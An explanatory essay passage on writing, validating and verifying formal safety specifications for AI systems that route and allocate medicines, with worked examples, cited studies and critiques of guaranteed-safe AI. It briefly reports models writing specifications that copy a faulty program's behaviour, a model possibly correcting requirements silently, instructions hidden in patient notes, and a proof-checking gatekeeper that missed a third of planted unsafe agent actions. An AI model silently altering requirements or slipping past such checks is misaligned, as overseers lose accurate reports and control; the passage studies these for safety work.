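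A well-known argument for minimising the total comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which Skalse and Abate compare to their own. Suppose a planner's choices among gambles follow the usual rules of expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. People who favour Plan B can reject one of the theorem's assumptions, for instance by holding that how risk is spread matters in itself, even when each person's expected outcome stays the same. The theorem also does not specify the weights, so a planner could give rural patients more weight and still satisfy it.

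The weights used to share stock between countries can reflect commercial factors as well as medical need. The factors ARIA lists include, for example, whether a customer has priority status. If two countries have equally ill patients, but one pays £1,000 a pack and the other pays £250, a system that measures shortages by lost revenue will count a patient in the first country four times as much as one in the second. A company may have commercial reasons for this weighting, but calling it a patient-safety priority would be misleading.

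### Taking a price from health economics

A writer who needs a price for harm can start from one that a public body already uses. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new medicines are good value for the National Health Service. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length and quality of the life gained. One QALY is a year in full health.

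The standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. It was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026.

With this range, the writer can convert the weighted sum's switching points into QALYs. The first, £1.56 million, corresponds to between 45 and 62.5 QALYs. If each of the 400 packs treats one patient, rerouting is worth its cost when a degraded delivery takes an average of six to eight weeks of healthy life from each patient, and replacement only when it takes about 2.4 to 3.4 years. A clinician can judge whether a weaker dose of this medicine could do that much harm, which is far easier than judging whether £1.56 million is the right price.

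But NICE's figure depends on government policy, so it is not a neutral measurement of what health is worth. The government decided on the increase, which was the first formal one since NICE's creation in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE says the new thresholds aim to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. Suppose patients lose 48 QALYs from a degraded delivery. That loss is priced at £1.44 million at the top of the old range, so the lorry continues, and at £1.68 million at the top of the new range, so it goes to the cold store. A trade negotiation would have changed the route even though the medicine and the patients were the same.

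NICE's limit on cost per QALY varies. For ultra-rare diseases, it can be £100,000 to £300,000, partly because evidence is hard to gather for so few patients. NICE can also accept a higher cost per QALY for some cures and for diseases that involve large health inequalities.

The thresholds are also meant for deciding how much the health service should pay for a new benefit. But someone deciding whether a distributor may expose patients to a risk to save its own money could reasonably set a higher price, as British workplace law does. A writer could therefore treat NICE's range as a minimum. Where the law doesn't let cost count against safety at all, as with medical devices in the EU, no saving can justify a breach.

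### Whether business goals belong in a safety specification

ARIA mixes business goals with safety both in its general definition and in its plans for deciding where to build or close factories. The safety requirements in those plans include a business goal, apparently to avoid investing in supply that nobody needs, but a wording error reverses it to "significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required".

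There are reasonable arguments for including cost and delivery goals in a specification. Money and medicine wasted on one shipment can't be used for other patients. A specification that ignores cost may be so expensive to meet that the company switches the system off and goes back to a less reliable process. Cost also affects the result even when the specification leaves it out, because it influences which limits people choose and which options they put in the model.

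The main argument against combining patient safety with cost and delivery is that a certificate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a safety specification requires the total expected loss to be at most £30,000, counting a degraded delivery as a loss of £1 million and a late one as £200,000. The expected loss is £27,000 for continuing, £36,000 for rerouting and £150,500 for replacement. Only continuing meets the specification, and it does so because it is cheap, even though it is the option most likely to give patients degraded doses. A hospital that received the certificate could not tell how much of the result was due to safety.

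Cost targets also change far more often than views about acceptable harm. If both are in one formula, the company has to revisit the safety argument whenever a fuel price or contract changes. If the safety limits are separate, the company can change its cost goals and retrain the system, and the verifier can check the new policy against the same limits. Regulators and hospitals can also read the limits without the company revealing its margins.

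Separation seems better for these reasons, provided that "safety" covers missing doses as well as bad ones. The safety specification would contain limits on degraded deliveries, shortages and how unevenly risk is spread. Waste would count as a safety issue when it leaves patients without medicine, but not when it only lowers profit. A separate document would make cost the objective when choosing among policies that meet the safety specification, and would state the price each safety limit implies. Most of ARIA's other proposed uses already have roughly this structure. In its plans for production scheduling, for example, the system optimises output within fixed limits on equipment, staffing and risk.

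A system that minimises cost will use up whatever risk the limits allow. The policy that sends one lorry in 16 straight on does this. A limit of 0.005 will tend to become the usual rate of degraded deliveries rather than a rarely reached maximum, so whoever sets it should pick a rate they would accept on every shipment.

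## Checking that the specification says what was meant

ARIA's safety requirements for planning factory capacity five to ten years ahead are almost certainly missing a "not". The first requirement forbids a significant shortfall in meeting demand. The second, as printed, requires significant investment in unneeded supply, which it was presumably meant to forbid.

Human readers tend to put the word back, often without noticing, but a verifier works on the formula it receives. Let w be the money a company has spent on unneeded capacity, and suppose "significant" means more than £50 million. The intended requirement and the printed one are then

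P≥0.9 [ G≤10y w ≤ £50m ]

P≥0.9 [ F≤10y w > £50m ].

If the second formula went into the specification, the system would have to recommend factories that nobody needs, and its certificate would still be valid. Verification cannot catch this mistake because it only checks the system against the specification. Catching it requires validation, which checks that the specification expresses what people want.

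### Validation when proofs are cheap

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Ammann's thesis for ARIA therefore calls for tools that help people state their requirements and then audit the formal version, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents attach a checkable proof to each action, but adds that such a proof does not establish that the specification is right.

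*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that looks for programming tasks whose tests conflict with their written descriptions. Of 99 wrong verdicts audited, none came from the proof checker. About 69% came from matching the formal version of the description to the formal version of the tests, and another 20% came from specifications that were wrong or too narrow. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of a project that used AI agents to verify an operating system.

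### Asking planners what the documents leave out

A specification can be wrong because its writer never learned what the experts know. The planners HASH interviewed for ARIA routinely correct their planning tools by hand. They know that forecasts for some markets are always biased, that COVID distorted the sales history, and that no system yet includes the coming tariffs.

Suppose the forecast for one country is 10 million packs a year, but planners know that forecasts there run 20% too high, so real demand is about 8.3 million. A specification that forbids any shortfall against the forecast would make the company build capacity for about 1.7 million packs that nobody will buy. The specification's writer is more likely to learn about the forecast error by asking planners about particular decisions ("Which plan did you reject last year, and why?") than by asking them for their rules.

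The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews and simulations for collecting and checking requirements in healthcare, though not as the only methods. It gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care. Clinicians might ask for alerts that tell them what the AI is doing without overloading them. Designers can then show the clinicians a prototype and ask how well it meets that requirement.

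Interviews alone would not catch the missing "not". HASH used its interviews partly to collect safety criteria, and the mistake still got into print. To catch it, someone has to check the written requirement with the planners, preferably by describing a consequence they can judge: "This rule rejects a ten-year plan that meets all demand and leaves no factory idle. Is that right?"

### Looking for contradictions

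Software can do part of this checking, such as finding requirements that contradict each other. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model to translate 64 safety requirements into logical formulas. The requirements were for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They then ran the formulas through an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that none exist. If none exist, the requirements contradict each other, and the solver identifies a group that conflicts. It found no contradiction among the 64.

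Hall and Eiers also rewrote each of the 64 requirements to contain a plausible fault, such as a changed threshold or the wrong action, and put the faulty versions into the set one at a time. None of the faults caused a contradiction. For example, one original requires the machine to disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. The faulty version requires the opposite, yet it is also consistent with the other 63 requirements. Comparing each faulty version with its original exposed 63 of the 64 faults, but the writer of a new specification has no correct original to compare with.

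The capacity requirement passes this check too, because a company can meet all demand and still waste £50 million. Overbuilding also makes a shortfall less likely. The solver would find a contradiction only if the specification also set a tight budget. For example, if the necessary factories cost £200 million and the budget is £220 million, no plan can both meet demand and waste £50 million.

### Looking for formulas that are too easy to satisfy

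A requirement is useless if no system could break it. Hall and Eiers used the solver to check whether the condition that triggers each rule can occur, whether each requirement can be broken, and whether other requirements already enforce the same thing. All the hemodialysis requirements passed the first two tests, but two were redundant.

One redundant requirement is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so a machine that meets it never has to sound the alarm. Deleting the alarm requirement would remove the patient's protection if the pressure fell anyway. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason to recheck the requirements.

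Small slips in logic can also make a formula trivial. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications written in the proof language Lean, lists "and" in place of "if … then", and the reverse, among the typical errors. Suppose a company requires a trial run in which the load gets too warm at some point and the alarm sounds:

F (too warm ∧ alarm).

If the writer uses ⇒ instead of ∧, the formula is true as soon as the load is cool for a moment, so a lorry with a broken alarm passes the trial.

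The missing "not" doesn't make the capacity requirement trivial in this sense, because some plans meet it and others don't. Running absurd policies through the verifier to see which ones pass is a cruder test, but it does catch the mistake. For example, a plan to build a second copy of every factory the company owns meets both printed requirements. A policy that never does anything is also worth including, because it exposes specifications that contain only prohibitions.

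### Finding cases where two versions disagree

If a sentence has more than one meaning, independent translations of it will sometimes differ. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each hemodialysis requirement five times, then used the solver to look for a state that one version allowed and another forbade. They found such states for 12 of the 64 requirements. In one case, the original document gave one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min.

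The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all five translations of each agreed. Agreement shows that the model translates the new wording consistently, but all five translations may have the same wrong meaning, so somebody who knows the machine has to approve each change.

People can check a specification without reading logic if they see cases instead of formulas. In the method from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), the user sees one concrete case on which two candidate formulas give different verdicts and says which verdict is right. In the paper's experiments, a program that knew the correct answers took the user's place, so the results don't show how well people would answer.

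A few cases may be enough to distinguish many candidate formulas. *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing* (2025) takes the rule "a professor cannot teach colleagues" and six formulas that might express it. Three cases tell all six apart. Two would be too few, because two yes-or-no answers can form only four patterns.

A plan that meets all demand with no idle factories would be enough to expose the mistake in the capacity requirement, because the intended version accepts it and the printed version rejects it. But the solver needs both versions to find this case, and five faithful translations of the printed sentence would all contain the same mistake. An easy safeguard is to add the opposite of every requirement as a candidate, so that someone has to judge at least one case for each.

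### Replaying past decisions

A company can also apply the specification to its past decisions and look at the ones that fail. Suppose it has records of 12 capacity plans, of which nine worked well and three left it with expensive, idle factories. The nine good plans would fail the printed requirement and the three bad ones would pass, which would make the mistake obvious.

Few companies have records that good. ARIA's report notes that data on past decisions and the reasons for them are sparse, especially for shortages and the sharing of stock. Capacity plans are rarer still, and their results take years to appear. Rules about rare events may have no past cases to test them against.

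A failed replay can also mean that the old decision was wrong. Clinicians probably broke Festor and colleagues' sepsis rules by mistake in some cases and as a deliberate exception in others, so someone with clinical knowledge would have to review individual cases before anyone changed a rule.

### Review by people who did not write it

Advocates of formal specifications often say that humans can read and check them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 specifications, written in signal temporal logic, for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

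Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on valid ones and badly on those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Showing the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

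The task was harder than spotting a missing word, and most participants were new to the subject. But training doesn't solve the problem: participants familiar with formal methods scored higher but still tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic misread "eventually" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that nothing protects a writer who misunderstands a formula, because the tool applies it as written.

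An independent reviewer could therefore easily approve the capacity requirement. Reviewers are more likely to notice a mistake if they have to predict the verifier's verdicts on a few plans before seeing them. The company can also test its reviewers by deliberately deleting "not" in a few places and counting how many of the deletions they find. AI reviewers may also help. The operating-system project had several agents review each design before attempting a proof, which found many specification problems at once instead of one per hour-long proof attempt.

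### Specifications drafted by AI

Language models can turn medical guidelines into rules that a computer can run, but they leave things out. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate NICE's guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. Three clinicians compared the resulting 40 pancreatic cancer rules and 56 lung cancer rules with the original text. Accuracy on the lung guideline was about 55%.

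The model rarely invented content. Its most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". It also lost the order of events. For example, it did not represent the drainage as a separate step in "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct". It produced no rule for some statements, especially those about the health service as a whole, such as a duty on every cancer alliance to provide rapid access to scans.

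Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients. About 11% of the recommendations were wrong, and about 23% of those that should have appeared were missing. They attribute most of these errors to the step that extracts facts from the patient's description, not to the rules. But the 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test provides no evidence about the rest. The software also treats any fact missing from the record as false. If nobody has recorded whether a patient has jaundice, a rule for patients without jaundice applies.

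In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), language models translated food-safety law into Gherkin, a structured form of English built from "given", "when" and "then". Reviewers judged the results mostly or fully complete in 94% of 120 ratings, and found only three specifications implausible. But they were only reading the specifications, and Siu and colleagues' participants also tended to approve what they read.

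Temporal logic adds more ways to get a specification wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) collected 450 formulas from six models and sorted the mistakes into types, including missing or misused temporal operators and badly chosen predicates. Hall and Eiers avoided temporal operators, so the formula for "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" described only the current moment.

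The most worrying error is a specification that copies a fault from the system it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models a written requirement and a program that might not meet it, and asked for a specification to check the program against. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty, and each model wrote a valid specification that was faithful to the requirement for only about a quarter of these.

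GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, wrote specifications that let 33 faulty programs pass. In 27 of those cases, it had based the specification on the program's behaviour instead of the requirement. Its true share of faithful specifications may be higher than a quarter, because 303 specifications were too complex for the researchers' method to classify. All three models ran with reasoning turned off, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do.

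The obvious remedy, having the model work out the requirement before it sees the program, hardly helped by itself in Wang and colleagues' study. It raised the number of faithful specifications across the three models from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of feedback and revision raised it to 799. The same risk arises for the shipment if a company gives the model its existing routing software and asks for a specification. If the software diverts lorries at 8.5°C, the draft may permit 8.5°C too.

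Taking a vote among many drafts can also select a wrong specification, because models repeat their mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The most common of 30 drafts, with eight votes, accepted −1 for every list, while the correct version had five votes. A shipment specification with the same fault would let the system report that the depot has no replacement packs even when it has some.

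Dai and colleagues instead have the model write each specification twice, in two formal languages designed to express the same idea with different structures. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On one set of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all correct behaviour caught 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

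None of this would restore the missing "not", because the mistake is in the source text. Neither would translating a formula back into English and then into logic again. All 64 hemodialysis requirements kept their meaning in that test, and the capacity requirement presumably would too. A model might correct the odd sentence without reporting it. That would produce the right formula, but people would go on reading the wrong text, so a model that drafts specifications should report every such correction.

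### Testing a clause from a dosing specification

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that the writing of specifications for AI has not yet become an engineering discipline, with shared terms, design principles and rules for approving changes. One of their illustrations is a specification for an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and may suggest doses. It has three main clauses:

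- Every dosing recommendation must cite at least one source from an approved pharmacology collection, in the edition from the last quarter of 2025 or later.
- Information about one patient must never appear in queries from a session about another.
- Before any recommendation, the system must check the patient's allergies and current medicines for contraindications, which are reasons not to give a drug. If it finds any, it must block the recommendation and alert a human.

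These clauses must hold even if somebody hides instructions to the AI in the patient's notes. The document also names the committee responsible for it, lists who must approve a new version, and requires the hospital to keep audit records for seven years.

The first clause is called "no_unverified_dosing", but its text requires only a citation. It has at least three possible meanings, and two invented cases are enough to separate them:

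| Recommendation | Any approved source will do | The source must cover the same drug | The source must support this dose for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg of vancomycin, citing an entry on aspirin | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 10,000 mg of vancomycin, citing the entry on vancomycin | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The literal text has the first meaning, so both recommendations pass. The contraindication check may not stop the second recommendation either, because it covers allergies and other medicines. The clause's name suggests the third meaning, which a clinician would also expect.

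A program can check the first meaning without help, and the second if every source is labelled with its drug. The third requires a pharmacist or a trained network to judge medical evidence. A hospital could reasonably choose the second meaning and leave the dose to a pharmacist, but it should then rename the clause, because clinicians may trust the name. It should also decide what happens when a later edition withdraws a source, because the clause as written would still accept a citation from 2025.

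### Whose risk tolerance counts

Sometimes people who all understand a test case still disagree about it, and better wording cannot resolve the disagreement. Suppose a load of medicine has a 1% chance of containing weakened doses. A patient with no other treatment may want it delivered, while one who could switch to another drug may not. The clinician has to answer for the treatment, the regulator has to consider every other load the same rule would pass, and the company pays for a replacement if the load is rejected.

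Under Kumar and Jha's dosing specification, the medical director and the head of information security approve each new version, and patients have no say. Habli's view is that the people who bear a risk should help judge whether it is acceptable. This suggests a different division of work, in which patients and clinicians set the limits on harm, regulators set minimum standards that nobody can relax, and the company minimises cost within both. Patients and clinicians would still have to agree with each other on those limits.

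The people setting the limit could deliberate, hearing the evidence and arguing until they agree. Someone who wants almost no risk of a weakened dose may change their mind on learning that a stricter limit would make more deliveries late. But confident and well-informed people tend to dominate discussions. The company's staff know the figures best, and the sickest patients are the least likely to attend. Recording each person's view in private before and after the discussion would at least show whose views moved towards whose.

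Bargaining treats the limit as something to negotiate. In the economist John Nash's solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose a new routing system saves £1 million a year, and the company and a patients' group bargain over how much of it to spend on extra safety. If neither side gets anything without a deal, and both value each pound equally, they split the money equally and £500,000 goes to safety. If the company could make £400,000 without a deal, it gets £700,000 and only £300,000 goes to safety. The patients' need is the same in both cases, but £200,000 less is spent on their safety because the company has a better alternative to a deal. Patients who depend on a medicine will usually be in the weaker position.

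Ammann's thesis lists deliberation and bargaining as research aims, including for cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known, but it reports no trial of either.

Voting is quicker and always produces a result if there are two options and no tie, but a majority can leave a minority with most of the risk. In the earlier example of scarce packs, if every patient votes for their own safety, Plan A wins by 300 votes to 100, although it gives rural patients six times the risk of a missed dose that city patients face. A limit on each patient's risk could rule out Plan A, and people are more likely to agree on such a limit before they know which hospital they will depend on.

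## Verifying an AI system against the specification

Once people have agreed on a specification, a verifier can check whether the AI system meets it. The specification has to be more exact than "the load stays cold", which leaves room to argue about whether a system has passed. A pass-or-fail criterion has a threshold, a time horizon, a range of conditions and a named world model. For the carrier in the shipment case, it might read:

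*In version 4 of our transport model, for any load that starts at 4°C or below and any outside temperature from 5 to 35°C, the probability that the load reaches 8°C within 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000.*

Changing any part of the specification can change the verdict. A policy that passes at 35°C may fail at 38°C. A policy exactly at the limit for one journey has about a 50% chance of at least one failure in 7,000 journeys, so it would far exceed the same limit if that limit applied to a whole year. The verdict also applies to only one version of the policy, so the company has to verify again after retraining it.

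### Three ways to check

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, from improvised tests at level 1 to tools at levels 4 and 5 that keep adjusting the inputs to provoke a failure. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and methods at level 8 also calculate how much they have left to cover. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure within the model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that nobody could follow.

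A small invented model shows how three common methods work. Every ten minutes, the load warms by 0.25°C with probability 1/3 and cools by 0.25°C with probability 2/3. At 3°C the cooling unit switches off, so the load stays at 3°C instead of cooling further. These probabilities already include the effects of the policy's actions.

**Probabilistic model checking** calculates the risk exactly by working backwards from the limit. A load at 7.75°C has a 1/3 chance of reaching 8°C in the next ten minutes. A load at 7.5°C needs two warm steps in a row, so its chance of reaching 8°C within 20 minutes is 1/9. With 30 minutes left, a load at 7.75°C can reach the limit at once or cool to 7.5°C and reach it from there, and its total risk is

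1/3 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 11/27, or about 41%.

A computer repeats this for all 20 temperatures below the limit and all 144 ten-minute steps in a day, which takes fewer than 3,000 small calculations. Where the model allows more than one choice, it assumes the worst case.

The method's weakness is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of packs. In this model, one pack has 21 possible temperatures, two packs have 441 combinations, and ten packs have about 17 trillion.

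**Certificate functions** avoid this search. They give each state a number, chosen so that a few checks on single steps prove something about the whole journey. A supermartingale is a certificate function whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. In the small model, let V = (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the number of steps between the load and 8°C. A warm step doubles V and a cool step halves it, so the expected value after one step is

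1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V.

At 8°C, V equals 1. If V doesn't rise on average, the probability of ever reaching 8°C is at most V's starting value, because a higher probability would make the average rise. A load at 4°C is 16 steps below the limit, so its risk would be at most 1 in 65,536.

But the condition fails at 3°C, where V can double but can't halve. The expected rise there is V/3, or about 3.2 in 10 million. Over the 144 steps in a day, this adds at most 0.000046 to the bound. The total is then about 0.000061, or 1 in 16,000, so the load meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a day. The bound exceeds that limit after about 44 hours, so this certificate would not cover a two-day journey.

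Anyone can check this argument with a calculator, however long it took to find V. Finding a suitable function is the hard part for a realistic system. Developers often train a neural network to act as the function and then check it with another program. Failing to find a suitable function doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and a function that works may give a bound far above the true risk.

**Repeated simulation** runs the policy in the model many times and counts the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5% when

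n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 simulated runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would get through that many runs without a failure at most 5% of the time. This does not mean the system has a 95% chance of being safe, and the result applies only within the simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply a common rule of thumb to a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the formula above, the confidence in that conclusion is only about 63%, and reaching 95% would take about three million miles without an intervention.

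A test that allows no failures will reject many acceptable systems. A system with a true failure rate of 6 in 100,000 meets the limit but has an 83% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 runs. The company can allow one failure if it plans about 47,400 runs, but it has to commit to that plan before it starts. If it adds runs after each failure until the total looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. If it changes the policy after a failure, it has to restart the test.

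| Method | What it accepts | What it guarantees within the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | A model with few enough states to search | The exact probability, or the worst case | The number of states multiplies with every variable |
| Certificate function | Models with very many or infinitely many states | An upper bound, sometimes a loose one | Someone has to find the function |
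| Repeated simulation | Any simulator and any policy, however large | A bound at a stated level of confidence | It can miss rare events, and every uncertainty needs a probability |

A company whose system routes hundreds of loads would probably have to simulate the whole system and prove properties of small parts, such as the rule that sends a load that is getting warmer to a cold store.

### The gap between the model and the world

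In all three methods, the world model may be wrong. If the probability of error is at most 0.001 per step, the rule used earlier for the 21 hourly steps gives a property proved over 100 steps an assurance of only about 90.5%. Even if errors tend to occur together, the risks over the 100 steps add up to at most 10%, so the assurance is at least 90%.

In this example, the model matters far more than the proof. A proved failure rate of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.01 percentage points to a possible 9.5% from model error. Making the proof a hundred times stronger would hardly change the total, but making the model ten times more reliable would raise the assurance to about 99%. Keeping model error below 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps would require an error rate of about one in a million per step. Showing this by observation would require about three million correct ten-minute predictions in a row, or 57 years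 of driving by one lorry.

The 90% figure is cautious because it counts every modelling error as a failure, though most are harmless. Even so, the carrier can't honestly quote 1 in 10,000 as the risk to patients.

#### Ranges instead of single probabilities

When the evidence doesn't support a single number, the model can use a range instead. If 300 of 900 ten-minute readings show a warm step, the best estimate for the probability of a warm step is 1/3, but anything from about 30% to 36% is plausible. The verifier then has to show that the property holds for every value in the range.

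In the small model, the worst value is 36%. The certificate function must become V = (0.5625)ᵈ, and the bound on the daily risk rises from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 2,000. The load now fails the criterion, although the lorry has not changed. Narrowing the range to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 34,000 readings, so the carrier may find it cheaper to start with colder loads.

#### Rare disruptions

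Rare events provide less data. If a port has had no strikes in ten years, the formula used for the simulation runs can rule out only a yearly strike probability above 26%. A modeller who writes "1%" is making a judgement, but that number will be used in the simulation as if it were a fact.

Simulation may never produce such events. If a disruption occurs in 1 in 50,000 simulated journeys, there is a 55% chance that 30,000 runs contain none, so a policy that fails in every disruption could still pass. It would also meet the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 journeys, because it would fail in only 1 in 50,000. But a per-journey limit does not account for the hundreds of loads that one disruption can affect on the same day.

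Simulating the disruption separately is better. If 299 runs all include a port closure and none fails, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate during closures is below 1%, without knowing how often ports close. The specification can then set a separate limit for days when a port is closed.

#### How suppliers react

People may also change their behaviour in response to the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier driving. ARIA proposes, among other uses, a system that monitors suppliers for signs of declining quality and may move orders elsewhere. A supplier that expects to lose orders might delay reporting problems, or give its other customers priority before the replacement supplier is ready.

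Whether a verified policy works in practice also depends on how other companies react. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 spare packs, and five companies have each verified a policy that orders 400 of them in a shortage. All five certificates can be valid, because each company's model assumes that all 1,000 packs are available to it, but the supplier can fill only two of the orders in full.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set. The set can't include everything, because if every supplier might deliver nothing, no policy can keep hospitals in stock. The modeller might assume that at most one supplier fails at a time, but that assumption needs evidence, because a shortage of one ingredient can stop several suppliers at once.

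### The case against formal guarantees

Critics think this gap is too wide to justify the word "guarantee". Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies in particular to Andrew Dickson, who wrote a long essay against the approach in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library. Their arguments rest on several premises, and the paper answers some more convincingly than others.

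#### Proofs are about models

Dickson's main premise is that a proof covers a simplified description of the world, not the world itself. In his example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software was free of certain design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a transistor would fail on the way.

Ammann accepts the premise but denies that it makes the guarantees worthless. A model can be correct without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50°C, it is correct for any temperature below that limit. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

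In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's post, he dismisses the idea that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative.

For the shipment, both sides are partly right. A carrier can measure how fast loads warm and add a margin, as in the range from 30% to 36%. It can't bound a supplier's reactions this way, and a range that is certain to be correct may be too wide to prove anything.

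#### Complete data on the starting state is unobtainable

Dickson argues that a formal guarantee needs complete, detailed data on the initial conditions. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need such data. To show that no pack exceeds 8°C, a verifier needs an upper bound on the warmest pack's temperature, not the temperature of each of the 400 packs.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, since predicting whether a virus harms people would mean simulating a whole human body. Ammann thinks it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, but concedes that parts of the plan are beyond current capabilities. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Similarly, a cautious model of a medicine shipment will reject some sound loads, and patients may then go without.

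#### Guarantees promise zero failures

Dickson says that advocates believe they can guarantee 0% failure rates for complex systems in the physical world, and that their claims would be more reasonable if they offered only rough estimates. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, says this description is inaccurate because the specification may allow harmful outcomes with some probability. Ammann adds that there are useful guarantees between certainty and a rough estimate, such as a proof that the chance of a subsystem exceeding 15°C is at most 1%.

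The replies describe the position paper correctly, but some of its authors make stronger claims elsewhere. One of them, Steve Omohundro, wrote under Ammann's post that any safety approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods. Another commenter pointed out that "guaranteed" is a misleading name for what is meant to be one layer of protection among several.

#### Neural networks are too large to verify

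Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small modern model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The network in Vancomycert is tiny by comparison. Omohundro agrees that verifying large networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes a gatekeeper, a simple program that doesn't have to analyse the network. It lets an action through only if the action comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

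Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a gatekeeper of this kind on an AI agent that could change files in a closed test environment. The gatekeeper blocked 67% of the unsafe actions planted in the experiment, short of the 95% target, and never blocked a harmless action. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The gatekeeper's proofs were sound, but the conditions they checked did not cover the unsafe actions it missed. Koomullil also distinguishes checking that an output has a stated property from checking that the output is true of the world. The system does not attempt the second check.

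#### Guarantees last only a short time

Dickson expects guarantees to hold for short periods at best. Ammann thinks short guarantees are still useful, and considers it an open question how long they can last. A company can let a policy run for a limited time and renew its permission only if a verifier approves it again. This works for a lorry that needs a new decision every ten minutes. It helps much less with a decision to build a factory, which nobody can reverse at the next check.

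#### A certificate may not match the system in use

Another objection Ammann lists is that outsiders can't easily confirm that a certificate applies to the system in front of them. Dalrymple and colleagues count independent checking among the benefits of their approach. A hospital could check the software by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running policy with the one on the certificate. Somebody would also have to inspect the lorry's loggers, door seals and cooling unit, and keep inspecting them as they age.

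#### The approach suits only narrow tasks

Ammann agrees that formal guarantees suit some tasks much better than others. Supply chains and electrical grids are among the better fits. Formal guarantees are poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, and to chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open conversation. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood tasks to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important.

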